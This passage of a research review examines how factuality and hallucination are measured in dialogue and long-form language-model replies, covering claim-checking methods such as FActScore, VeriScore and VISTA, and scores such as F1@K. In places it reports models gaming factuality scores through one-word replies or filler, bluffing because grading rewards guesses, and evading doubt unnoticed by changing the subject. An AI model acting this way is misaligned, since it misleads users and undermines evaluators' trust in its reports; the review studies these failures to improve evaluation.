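| BART given the gold sentence | 39.1 | 61.2 | 40.1 |

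The second row shows that unigram F1 gives little credit for knowledge. A program that repeats the gold sentence states exactly the fact the human chose, yet it scores 35.9. A model that learns to rephrase the gold sentence like a wizard scores only slightly higher, at 39.1. BART scores 21.0 without retrieval, so even perfect retrieval could add only about 18 points, compared with 78 on Natural Questions.

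Ordinary retrieval also often misses the gold sentence. When Shuster and colleagues checked a search model of the kind used in the fourth row, its five retrieved passages contained the gold sentence for about 37% of turns. Each passage is about 100 words long, so the dialogue model still had to find the right sentence in it.

Knowledge F1 responds more strongly to retrieval, rising by 8.3 points in the table, compared with 1.5 for unigram F1. On the test conversations about seen topics, the contrast is sharper for FiD-RAG, short for Fusion-in-Decoder with a search model trained by RAG. It processes each retrieved passage alongside the conversation, then combines the results before writing a reply. Its Knowledge F1 was 29.6, compared with 17.4 for BART without retrieval, but its unigram F1 was 21.1, compared with 20.9, so unigram F1 alone would suggest that retrieval made almost no difference.

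Neither score measures whether a reply is true. If "retired", "French", "English" and "footballer" all count as rare, the false reply in the footballer example gets a Rare F1 of 0.67, and the true one about the World Cup gets 0. Knowledge F1 has the same flaw, since a reply can reuse nearly every word of the gold sentence and still get the decisive word wrong. Knowledge F1 is also low when a model draws on a different, equally suitable sentence. A higher score is not always better, because human replies reach only 35.9. The model that received the gold sentence scored 61.2, which suggests that it stayed much closer to Wikipedia's wording than people did.

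### What the judges found

Since no word count can settle whether the replies were true, Shuster and colleagues had people read them. The judges assessed 100 replies from each model to conversations on unseen topics. They saw the conversation, the human's reply, the gold sentence and, for models with retrieval, the retrieved passage that shared the most words with the model's reply. They then answered four questions:

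- Does the reply make sense, both by itself and in the conversation?
- Is it engaging, so that the judge wants to continue?
- Does it contain some correct knowledge?
- Is some of it factually wrong, or a mixture of ideas?

A reply could contain both correct knowledge and an error, and the judges could answer "unclear" when they could not decide. The study defines hallucination by the last question.

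| Model | Passages | Consistent | Engaging | Some correct knowledge | Some error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, from memory | – | 81.8% | 85.5% | 34.1% | 68.2% |
| RAG, one passage per reply | 5 | 80.2% | 71.2% | 94.9% | 9.6% |
| RAG, passages mixed word by word | 5 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 93.2% | 17.0% |
| RAG, passages mixed word by word | 25 | 87.0% | 81.9% | 88.7% | 21.5% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 90.1% | 78.0% | 96.1% | 7.9% |
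| FiD-RAG | 25 | 87.6% | 81.4% | 81.4% | 19.8% |

About two replies in three contained an error without retrieval, compared with one in thirteen when FiD-RAG read five passages. On the same half of the test, unigram F1 rose from 18.7 for BART to 20.4 for FiD-RAG.

FiD-RAG's replies were engaging 78.0% of the time, compared with 85.5% for BART. Shuster and colleagues attribute the slight drops in engagingness to models relying too heavily on the retrieved text. With 100 replies per model, the 7.5-point difference is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance, but the fall in errors is far too large to be explained that way.

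The main reason for caution is that the judges were researchers from the laboratory that built the systems. They could probably also tell which replies came from a model with retrieval, because only those came with a retrieved passage. Someone who hoped that retrieval would work might have judged a doubtful reply more leniently. Such bias is unlikely to account for a fall of 60 percentage points, especially since many of BART's errors, such as describing Thierry Henry as English and born in 1931, are easy to check. But it could easily have affected the smaller differences between retrieval designs.

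Engagement is harder to judge because it is a matter of taste. The judges were professional dialogue researchers who read single replies and never talked with the model. A member of the public may tire of facts sooner in a ten-minute conversation.

Shuster and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the automatic scores and the judgements across their nine models. A correlation of −1 would mean that errors fell perfectly linearly as the score rose, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

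| | Unigram F1 | Knowledge F1 | Rare F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some error | −0.55 | −0.95 | −0.84 |
| Some correct knowledge | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Engaging | 0.10 | −0.66 | −0.40 |

Knowledge F1 tracked errors and correct knowledge best, by a wide margin. But the sample has only nine models, and BART without retrieval strongly influences the result because it is far from the rest on every factual measure. For the other eight, the published scores give a correlation between Knowledge F1 and errors of between −0.7 and −0.8. This is still strong, but Knowledge F1 could misrank two retrieval systems with similar scores. It also correlates negatively with engagement, so a developer who chose systems by Knowledge F1 alone would tend to choose duller ones.

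### When more text makes things worse

Giving the models more passages raised their error rates in dialogue, even though it made the right fact more likely to be among the passages. In the judges' table, going from five passages to 25 raised FiD-RAG's error rate from 7.9% to 19.8%, and that of RAG with mixed passages from 17.0% to 21.5%. Both became slightly more engaging.

In the validation conversations on unseen topics, FiD-RAG's unigram F1 rose from 22.0 with five passages to 22.7 with 25, while its Knowledge F1 fell from 25.5 to 22.3, then to 16.6 with 100 passages. The obvious explanation is that a model reading many passages at once mixes up facts about different people or things, which fits the judges' second description of an error, "an admixture of ideas".

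The design in the second row of the judges' table writes a candidate reply from each passage separately and then weighs the candidates, so it has fewer chances to combine two passages in one sentence. Its Knowledge F1 hardly changed when the number of passages rose from one to 50. It was the least engaging system in the table, at 71.2%, and the researchers suspect that considering more candidates favours replies that match the source closely and sound less like conversation.

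These models dated from 2021 and had at most a few hundred million parameters. In a later experiment by Li and Ouyang, GPT-4o-mini did nearly as well when given every candidate sentence as when given only the right one, which suggests that stronger models are less hindered by extra text.

### Does the model use what it finds?

A third possible reason for a flat score is that the model retrieves good text and then ignores it. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, found this in another part of KILT, the ELI5 dataset. ELI5 pairs questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", such as how jellyfish function without a brain, with paragraph-long answers. As in dialogue, many different answers can be good. KILT scores ELI5 by ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words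 come between them. In Petroni and colleagues' results, retrieval had lowered the score from 20.55 for BART to 14.05 for RAG.

Krishna and colleagues built a system that reached the top of the KILT ranking for ELI5, then replaced the passages it had retrieved with random paragraphs from Wikipedia. ROUGE-L went from 24.42 to 24.20. Volunteers who compared the two sets of answers preferred those based on real search results 40% of the time and those based on random paragraphs 33% of the time, and the rest were ties. With a setting that made the model's wording more varied, they preferred the answers based on random paragraphs, 37% to 31%. The answers were about equally good because the model was hardly using the passages it was given.

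Part of the reason was that at least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase among the training questions, so the model could often rely on an answer it had seen before. ROUGE-L was also a poor measure of answer quality. Giving the answer to a random training question, or copying the question several times, could score higher than RAG. The model scored higher than human-written answers, although volunteers preferred the human answers by 68% to 14%.

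Krishna and colleagues recommend swapping in random passages as a simple control in all later work of this kind. Shuster and colleagues did not report this control for dialogue, but their other results make it unlikely that their models ignored the passages. Knowledge F1 rose by more than half with FiD-RAG and fell again when the researchers added less relevant passages. The strongest evidence is that the error rate fell sharply, which would be hard to explain if the models were not using the passages. RAG may well have partly ignored its passages in KILT. Paranjape and colleagues found that a model trained in RAG's way used its passages less than one trained with their guide, particularly when the passage was not the top result.

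Conversation needs little knowledge in some datasets. Shuster and colleagues repeated their test on CMU Document Grounded Conversations, a set of 4,112 chats about films in which one or both speakers could read about the film. The word overlap between the supplied text and the human reply was only 5.2, compared with 35.9 in Wizard of Wikipedia. BART scored 15.8 from memory, 14.8 with retrieval and 15.5 when given the text the speaker had been reading. People in those chats mostly said what they thought of the film, and a model could imitate them without looking anything up.

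Wizard of Wikipedia is different because the task pushed people to use facts. Wizards had chosen a source sentence in nearly every turn, and a model that answered from memory was wrong in two replies out of three. The evidence therefore suggests that retrieval made the dialogue replies much more accurate, but unigram F1 mostly failed to reflect the improvement. Faulty data exaggerated the contrast with question answering in the early KILT figures. The conclusion depends heavily on one study's judges, but the rise in Knowledge F1, which doesn't rely on human judgement, also supports it.

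A one-point gain on a dialogue benchmark therefore can't be compared with a one-point gain on a question-answering benchmark. The dialogue gain may reflect a large improvement in accuracy, or only that the model now sounds more like a crowdworker.

### The same fact, asked both ways

In KILT's comparison, the questions and conversations are about different facts and are scored by different rules. Several recent studies instead test a model on the same fact, both on its own and within a longer answer, and score both by the same standard. These studies don't use real conversations or give the models retrieval, but they show how far knowledge in a short answer carries over into connected prose.

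For *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) chose 600 Wikipedia articles, half of them among the most viewed and half among the least. For each article, a language model wrote five short questions and one long question asking for all five facts together. The researchers checked and corrected the questions by hand, then put them to 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Another language model marked each fact as right or wrong.

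With almost every model, the short and long answers were either both right or both wrong for 73% to 78% of the facts. Two different wrong answers count as agreement. A model that got 45% of the short questions and 40% of the long ones right would reach 51% agreement by chance, so these figures are less impressive than they sound. Every model also had more facts wrong in both forms than right in both. A model with 75% agreement might have 25% of the facts right both times and 50% wrong both times. For the remaining 25%, the result depended on the form of the question, and the short answer was usually the correct one.

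In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues think that keeping track of several demands impairs the model's recall. The later questions were probably also harder to begin with, perhaps because the model that wrote them started with an article's best-known facts. If impaired recall were the only cause, and the first position carried no penalty, the same questions asked alone should average about 51%, but most of the models got only 30% to 50% of them right.

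The study also found that a model was more likely to get a fact right after a run of correct ones, with the rate rising from a baseline of 30% to 57% after four. Earlier correct answers may have helped the model get later ones right. But the articles ranged from very popular to very obscure, so a run of correct answers is also a sign that the model knows the topic well.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that longer responses contained a smaller share of correct statements. It tested several possible causes, and the main one was that models ran out of facts they could recall reliably, rather than early errors leading to later ones or the growing text making recall less accurate.

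Larger models show a gap too. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on facts about people, companies, films, diseases and astronomical objects. For each subject, it pairs one request that lists what the answer must cover, such as a film's director, cast, release date and running time, with a short question for every item. The researchers told the models to say when they were unsure, and measured accuracy as the share of correct facts among those a model stated without expressing doubt. They also asked each short question five times, and counted a fact as known if the model got it right at least once.

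| Model | Accuracy, asked alone | Accuracy, in a longer answer | Known facts stated correctly, alone | Known facts stated correctly, longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 76.9% | 95.1% | 87.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.7% | 75.3% | 97.4% | 96.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.7% | 73.7% | 97.4% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 75.2% | 70.2% | 92.5% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | 47.8% | 48.7% | 85.5% | 79.9% |

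GPT-4 got about one known fact in eight wrong or left it out in the longer answer, compared with one in twenty when asked for the fact alone. The row for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is harder to interpret because, combined with the other published rates, it implies that the model knew 87% of the facts in the short form and 75% in the long one, even though the same five attempts determine what counts as known in both. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

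Training a model on short or long answers does not automatically improve the other kind. Yang and colleagues trained models to express uncertainty and found that training on long answers also helped with short ones, but not the reverse. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reran two training methods that reward correct short answers in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* On open requests, models trained with one method gave long, imprecise replies, and models trained with the other gave one-word replies.

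Even on short-answer questions, a model may fail to recall a fact it has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they showed the model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they asked four questions without the text, in two wordings and in both directions. One direction might ask where the band Oasis played its first gig, and the other which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model had to get all four right in a majority of its attempts.

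GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning before answering. Reasoning let models recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not give directly. Recall failed most often for obscure subjects and for questions that reversed the fact's order in the source text.

In conversation, the cue is often weaker than any of these questions. Someone who calls Thierry Henry a favourite player has named a subject but has not asked about his nationality, clubs or year of birth. A model without retrieval has to recall a suitable fact from the name alone. A retrieved passage puts the fact into the model's input, so the model only has to read it. This probably explains much of why retrieval cut errors so sharply in Shuster and colleagues' experiment, and it suggests that a good closed-book score on direct questions is weak evidence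 of which facts the same model will bring up in a chat.

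## How are the facts in a free-form reply checked, and does the score reward saying little?

In Shuster and colleagues' experiment, a reply with one wrong date and an entirely wrong reply both counted as containing an error. That matters little when replies are a sentence or two long, but newer models write much more. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed information that Wikipedia supported with information that it did not. They therefore proposed marking each atomic claim, a single statement of fact taken from a longer reply.

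Researchers have since built many versions of this check, and most follow the same steps. Take the false reply "He is a retired English footballer", written about Thierry Henry:

1. A language model splits the reply into claims: he is retired, he is English, and he is a footballer.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, which here means replacing "he" with "Thierry Henry".
3. A search program looks for evidence in Wikipedia or on the web, often using the claim itself as the query.
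4. A language model reads the evidence and labels the claim as supported or unsupported.
5. The program combines the labels, usually into the share of claims that the evidence supports.

Two of the three claims are correct, so the reply scores 0.67. The same reply scored 0.80 on unigram F1, which does not identify the wrong word.

### FActScore and SAFE

The FActScore of one reply is the share of its claims that a chosen source supports. A model's FActScore is the average over the replies in which it did not decline to answer. Min and colleagues tried the method on biographies because these consist mostly of specific, checkable statements. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Freelancers corrected an automatic split of each reply into claims, and other freelancers checked the claims against Wikipedia. A reply contained 26 to 41 claims on average, depending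 on the system, and cost about $4 to check. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity, which searches the web, 71.5%.

To avoid that cost, Min and colleagues had a program find Wikipedia passages for each claim and a language model judge whether the claim was true. For each system tested, the best version of this check came within two percentage points of the human score. But true claims marked false and false claims marked true cancel out in an average, and the researchers acknowledge that the check is less reliable on individual claims.

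FActScore skips the second step. It can extract "His notable film credits include The Game" and check it as it stands, which works when the subject of the biography is known. SAFE, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024 for use on any topic, includes that step. According to *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), SAFE rewrites claims that contain vague references, discards those it classifies as irrelevant, and looks for evidence with Google Search.

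Song and colleagues found that SAFE's splitting step extracted too much. Its claims included "I am 1000% better", which is an opinion, and "3.2 is a number", which doesn't need checking. It also split one statement about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, so a single fact counted several times. Their own method, VeriScore, extracts only statements that evidence could confirm or refute, and uses the neighbouring sentences to work out what pronouns refer to. When three raters compared lists of claims from the two methods, they preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. However, to save time and money, Song and colleagues had left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of the worst claims.

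Each step can change the score. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same replies, and it extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them. The choice of evidence matters even more, because VeriScore gives a true claim the same label as a false one if the search finds nothing about it. When the researchers checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points and the ranking of the models changed. Two of them also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where their labels agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. A low score therefore tends to exaggerate how much a model gets wrong.

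Counting every claim equally can also give a high score to a reply that gets the key fact wrong. If a user asks which country Henry played for, and the model wrongly answers England and then adds nine true facts about his career, 90% of its claims are correct. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) found that in long replies that got the key fact wrong, the score was low after the first few claims and rose as the reply continued.

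### What a second turn adds

Suppose a model has told a user that Thierry Henry was born in 1977 and played for France. The user asks whether he won the World Cup with them. The model replies, "Yes, in 1998, when he was 18, and I think he's the best striker they've ever had."

Henry did win the World Cup with France in 1998, so the reply is true. But like the reply about George Harrison's age, it can't be checked by itself, because the checker has to assemble the claim from the model's "yes, in 1998", the user's question and the turn before that. Such cases are common. According to *BiCon-Gate* (2026), 42.1% of the claims in DialFact, a collection of dialogue claims for testing fact-checkers, contain a pronoun.

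The age is false, and it contradicts the birth year the model gave earlier, since anyone born in 1977 was at least 20 by the summer of 1998. A checker might find an article on the 1998 team that does not give Henry's age. It would then label the claim unsupported, and would detect the contradiction only if it also compared the claim with the earlier turn.

The remark about the best striker is an opinion, which no evidence could settle. FActScore checks every statement, so it would mark the opinion as unsupported and give the reply 1/3. A method that ignores opinions would give the reply 1/2.

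*TriQua* (2026) tests the rewriting step by having a language model read the extracted claim without the conversation and look for words that point to something outside the claim, such as "other conferences". The claim fails if the original text explains which conferences, but passes if the original is just as vague, because the splitting step did not cause the problem.

In real chats it is also hard to decide what to check. Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues (2025), in *WildClaims*, took 3,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT and extracted claims with two published methods, one of them VeriScore's. One method found 31,108 claims, with at least one in 45% of the conversations, and the other found 90,797, with at least one in 79%. Only about a third of the user messages asked for information, but replies to other messages also contained claims. For example, when asked to write a fake lawsuit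 over a punch in an Ontario park, ChatGPT based it on a law that does not exist. Joko and colleagues judged a sample by hand and considered 40% of one method's claims and 64% of the other's worth checking.

### VISTA

*VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker designed for conversations, which goes through the model's turns in order and keeps a running list of what the conversation has established.

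For each turn, a language model first reads the earlier conversation and splits the new message into claims, filling in names and drawing out what the message takes for granted. "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" becomes two claims, one about embroidery and one about what the speaker knew. The checker then compares each claim with the passage that the system had retrieved for that turn and with the running list. If neither directly supports the claim, it chooses one of four labels:

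| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | An opinion or personal experience that no outside source could confirm | The speaker's favourite painter is Claude Monet |
| Contradicted | The passage or an earlier verified claim says otherwise | A science park is an indoor laboratory, when the passage describes it as outdoors |
| Lacking evidence | Possibly true, but nothing available supports it | The Cleveland Guardians are Ohio's only baseball team, when the passage covers no other team |
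| Abstention | The model says it does not know, or declines to answer | The model does not know how many dog breeds there are |

Verified claims go on the running list. Opinions do too, because a model contradicts itself if it praises Monet in one turn and disparages him in the next. The other three kinds are left off the list.

Lewis and colleagues tested the checker on four collections of dialogue in which people had marked which replies their sources supported. FaithDial (2,229 marked turns) consists of Wizard of Wikipedia conversations. BEGIN (500) adds model replies to conversations from the same dataset, AIS (500) draws partly on that dataset, and FADE (639) uses replies that GPT-2, an early model, wrote from a database of facts. They ran the checker with eight language models doing the splitting and labelling: GPT-4o, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, two sizes of Llama 3.1, two of Qwen 3, and Mistral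 7B. With each model they also ran FActScore and a simpler method, in which the model reads the whole reply and gives a single verdict. They dropped FActScore's step of first cutting replies into sentences because it worked better without it.

The task was to say whether a turn contained anything its source did not support. These are the average accuracies across the eight models:

| Method | AIS | BEGIN | FaithDial | FADE |
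|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA | 62% | 80% | 75% | 64% |
| FActScore | 56% | 61% | 58% | 56% |
| One model as judge | 53% | 66% | 55% | 55% |

VISTA beat FActScore with every model on every collection. It beat the single judge in all but two cases, both with the larger Llama model. On AIS and FADE, it was still wrong about more than a third of the turns.

Some of those errors may be mistakes in the original marks. Three linguistics students checked 227 of the turns claim by claim and disagreed with the original marks on 26.4% of the turns. In most of these cases, they found something unsupported in a turn that the original annotators had passed. The students agreed closely with one another, but DeepSeek-V3 had drawn up the first list of claims for them, and seeing claims one by one may have made them stricter than the original annotators.

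VISTA with GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the students' labels on 92.5% of the turns. Flagging every turn would already have scored 83.3%, because that share of the turns contained something unsupported. VISTA with the larger Llama model scored below that baseline. Sorting single claims into the five possible labels is a harder test, and on it VISTA with GPT-5 reached 81.5%, compared with 47.1% for always choosing "verified".

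VISTA's benefit came mainly from its early steps. Using DeepSeek-V3 on FaithDial, it was right 81.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 77.2% when the splitting step could not see the earlier conversation, and to 70.2% when the instructions contained no worked examples. Removing the running list, the most distinctive part of the design, did not change accuracy, though the list does help occasionally. In one chat, a speaker said that everyone called Elvis the king of rock and roll, then mentioned the title again later, when the retrieved passage covered only Michael Jackson. Without the list, the later claim would have lacked evidence.

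VISTA's main weakness was in finding contradictions. The students labelled only eight of 888 claims as contradicted, although the researchers had deliberately included 20 conversations in which DeepSeek-V3 reported a contradiction. Most of those reports were probably false alarms. The researchers then tested VISTA on 500 other dialogues, half of which contained a turn that conflicted with an earlier one. With GPT-5, it caught only 15% of the contradictions. For example, the claims that the assistant's brother lives out of town and that the assistant's brother lives in the city could describe two brothers when read separately. When Lewis and colleagues also gave the checking step the whole conversation, GPT-5 caught 86%. But GPT-5 as a single judge caught 87%, with fewer false alarms, so splitting a reply into claims doesn't help find contradictions if the judge is strong enough.

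VISTA recognised refusals well, classifying 90.6% of 500 replies correctly in a separate test. But like any check against a supplied passage, it measures whether a reply is faithful to the passage, not whether it is true. The passages in these tests were short and all in English. Checking one FaithDial conversation took between ten seconds and three minutes.

### Why accuracy alone favours short replies

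A model can raise the share of its claims that are correct by making fewer claims. Min and colleagues note this problem with FActScore, which ignores refusals. ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies, and these may well have been the ones it would have got wrong. The researchers recommend always reporting the refusal rate and the number of claims with the score.

Length has a similar effect. In the biographies that Zhao and colleagues requested, the share of correct claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. A model that stops early gets a better score than one that continues, even if both know the same amount.

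Among the training methods that Amatya and colleagues repeated, one produced a model that gave one-word replies. It averaged 0.6 claims per biography, yet it had the highest share of supported claims of all the models, 37.4%, compared with 35.1% for the untrained model. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models trained to avoid errors also learned to give brief or uninformative answers. The researchers countered this by penalising replies with fewer claims than the original model's, and found that more claims came with lower accuracy.

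Short-answer tests also reward saying little if they count only the questions a model tries to answer. In Amatya and colleagues' comparison, one training method raised accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions from 18.1% to 21.5%. Accuracy over all the questions fell from 3.4% to 3.2%, because the model had mostly learned to decline more often.

### Counting what a reply leaves out

The usual remedy is to give credit for the number of true claims as well. It is hard to list everything a good long answer should contain, so LongFact, a set of prompts published with SAFE, came with a score that uses a fixed target, K. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) describes K as the number of supported claims beyond which a user no longer cares about getting more. The score, F1@K, combines two quantities:

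precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

recall at K = supported claims ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall at K ÷ (precision + recall at K)

With K set to 8, three replies would score as follows:

| Reply | Precision | Recall at 8 | F1@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One true claim, none false | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.22 |
| Six true claims, two false | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Eight true claims, eight false | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

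The cautious reply now comes last, and the one-word biographies in Amatya and colleagues' test come last too. But F1@K encourages guessing. As long as a reply has no more than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2 × supported claims ÷ (all claims + K)

One more claim therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being true is more than half the current F1@K. The reply with six true claims and two false ones has a score of 0.75, so adding a claim that is only 40% likely to be true would still raise its expected score. A reply that has just begun has a lower score, so even less likely claims would raise its expected score. A new claim has to be at least as reliable as the rest only once the reply has K supported claims.

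A fixed target for the number of facts suits essays and biographies because their writers all have roughly the same job, which is to cover the subject. In a chat, the right number changes from turn to turn. The turns that VISTA's annotators labelled contained 3.9 claims on average. With the target (K) of 20 that Amatya and colleagues used for biographies, a reply with four claims, all true, would score 0.33. Lowering K to 4 would give that reply full marks, but shorter replies would still score badly. A correct answer to a yes-or-no question contains one claim and would score 0.40. "I've seen some at the zoo" may contain no claim that anyone can check, and a reply with no supported claims scores 0. A model trained on this score would learn to pad both replies with facts.

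The choice of K also affects comparisons between models. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the replies being compared, so it depends on which models are included. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models shifted the F1@K of identical replies by more than 0.1.

They also found that methods such as VeriScore give credit for true claims unrelated to the request. Among the models that wrote at length, filtering out these claims lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 7 percentage points for biographies and by 11 to 15 for general requests. One of the training methods directly rewarded such filler, and the model trained with it produced filler.

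*Beyond Precision* (2026) replaces the fixed number with a list of facts for each question, taken from documents found by search, and measures how many of them the reply covers. In open-domain conversation, though, many facts would suit the next reply, as Eric and colleagues found, and a good partner uses only one or two.

### Replies that make no claims

For a chatbot, the first decision is how to count a reply such as "That's a great idea". Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, the report on a conversational model from Google, used two measures that differ only in the number they divide by:

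groundedness = replies whose claims a known source supports ÷ replies that make claims about the outside world

informativeness = replies whose claims a known source supports ÷ all replies

Three crowdworkers judged the model's reply to each of 784 turns from conversations published by Dinan and colleagues, and the majority decided. They labelled each reply as a whole, not claim by claim. A reply such as "That's a great idea" leaves groundedness unchanged and lowers informativeness. The instructions for the training data excluded claims that the model made in an invented role, such as having baked three cakes last week.

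The largest version, which could consult a search tool, reached a groundedness of 73.2%. It was more informative than crowdworkers who had no search tool, but much less informative than those who had one. Thoppilan and colleagues had good reason to measure content separately. In earlier research, judges found a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" sensible 70% of the time, more often than some large dialogue models.

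*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) addresses the same problem in a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. It counts an answer as truthful if it states nothing false, so a model that always said "No comment" would score 100%. The paper therefore also reports the share of answers that were both truthful and informative, meaning that they reduced the uncertainty the question raised. The best version of GPT-3 gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. For a human participant, the figures were 94% and 87%.

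The two pairs of measures can make the same model look very different. Suppose a model gives 100 replies, of which 30 make true claims that a source supports, 10 make false claims and 60 make no claims:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness (LaMDA) | 30 ÷ 40 | 75% |
| Informativeness (LaMDA) | 30 ÷ 100 | 30% |
| Truthful (TruthfulQA) | 90 ÷ 100 | 90% |
| Truthful and informative (TruthfulQA) | 30 ÷ 100 | 30% |

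TruthfulQA counts a reply without claims as a success, while groundedness excludes it from the calculation. The measures in the second and fourth rows agree only because the example assumes that every true claim helps the user. LaMDA's informativeness also counts well-sourced facts that the user did not want.

The 30% is a fair score for a model taking a quiz, where every question calls for an answer. In a chat, some of the 60 replies may have been appropriate because the user had announced a holiday or told a joke. Informativeness doesn't distinguish these replies from evasions, so it works best as a warning sign alongside groundedness. A system with high groundedness and very low informativeness may be avoiding facts.

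### Grading that rewards a guess

Scores that ignore refusals encourage models to say little, whereas ordinary right-or-wrong marking encourages them to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that right-or-wrong marking is one reason models still state falsehoods with confidence. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, "I don't know" earns nothing, but a guess might earn a point. Someone who doesn't know a person's birthday would score better on average by naming a date, which has an expected score of 1/365. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are therefore likely to produce models that bluff.

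Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks. Nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies on a scale, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could rank below a fair answer containing false statements. The researchers argue that adding a few hallucination tests would not help much as long as the tests that determine a model's reputation continue to reward guesses.

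They propose a penalty for wrong answers, which some school and university entrance exams already use, and they want the question itself to state how confident the model should be before answering. If that threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. For a model whose answer has probability p of being right,

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

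This is greater than 0 exactly when p is greater than t, so a model that wants the best score should answer only if it is more confident than the threshold. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the middle case, but its formula gives 3.)

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the remaining 40, the first says "I don't know" and the second guesses, getting 8 right. Under right-or-wrong marking, the second scores higher, 68 to 60. At a threshold of 75%, where each wrong answer loses 3 points, the first still scores 60, while the second scores 68 − 32 × 3, or −28.

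Stating the threshold in the question matters because no model can be the best at every threshold without knowing which one applies. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) instead kept the scoring rule secret from the systems it tested, to measure how readily each product declines to answer when nobody mentions a penalty. It deducted 4 points for an error, which corresponds to a threshold of 80%.

Models do not reliably follow the stated rule, however. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of Kalai and colleagues' argument published in *Nature*, uses an equivalent scoring rule in which an abstention earns t points and an error earns nothing. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the four leading models in that work abstained more often as the threshold rose, but that at 75% and 90% all four scored lower than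 a program that never answered.

Moon tested smaller open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 short questions. On a subset of 500, adding one line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the format, and the threshold had little effect even when Moon told them how likely the answer was to be correct. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model can identify the questions it would get wrong.

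Kalai and colleagues developed the rule for single questions. They suggest that a long reply could count as an error if it contains any falsehood, but that considering how many it contains would be more natural. One way to do that is to apply the penalty to each false claim. At a threshold of 75%, the reply with six true claims and two false ones would score 6 − 2 × 3, or 0 points, and the reply with a single true claim would score 1. F1@8 reverses the ranking, giving the longer reply 0.75 and the shorter one 0.22. At a threshold of 50%, the longer reply would also score higher, with 4 points to 1. Which reply is better depends on how much harm a false statement does, and F1@K has no setting for that.

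A penalty on each claim would also have no effect on small talk, since a turn without claims would neither gain nor lose points. But a model could then avoid all risk by never stating a fact. A model that is unsure in a quiz has to decline openly, so the marker can count how often it does, whereas in a conversation it can drop the doubtful fact and change the subject without anyone noticing. It can also hedge or ask the user what they meant. Kalai and colleagues count both among the many ways of expressing uncertainty that a choice between right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out.

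## Are the test conversations a sound basis for judging a model?

A good marking rule still gives a misleading result if the conversation is a poor test. The human replies that models imitate may be unreliable, and the model may never have to deal with its own earlier replies. The chat may not call for any facts, and whoever plays the user may not behave like a real user. Researchers have tried to fix each of these faults, with mixed success.

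### Human replies that go beyond their sources

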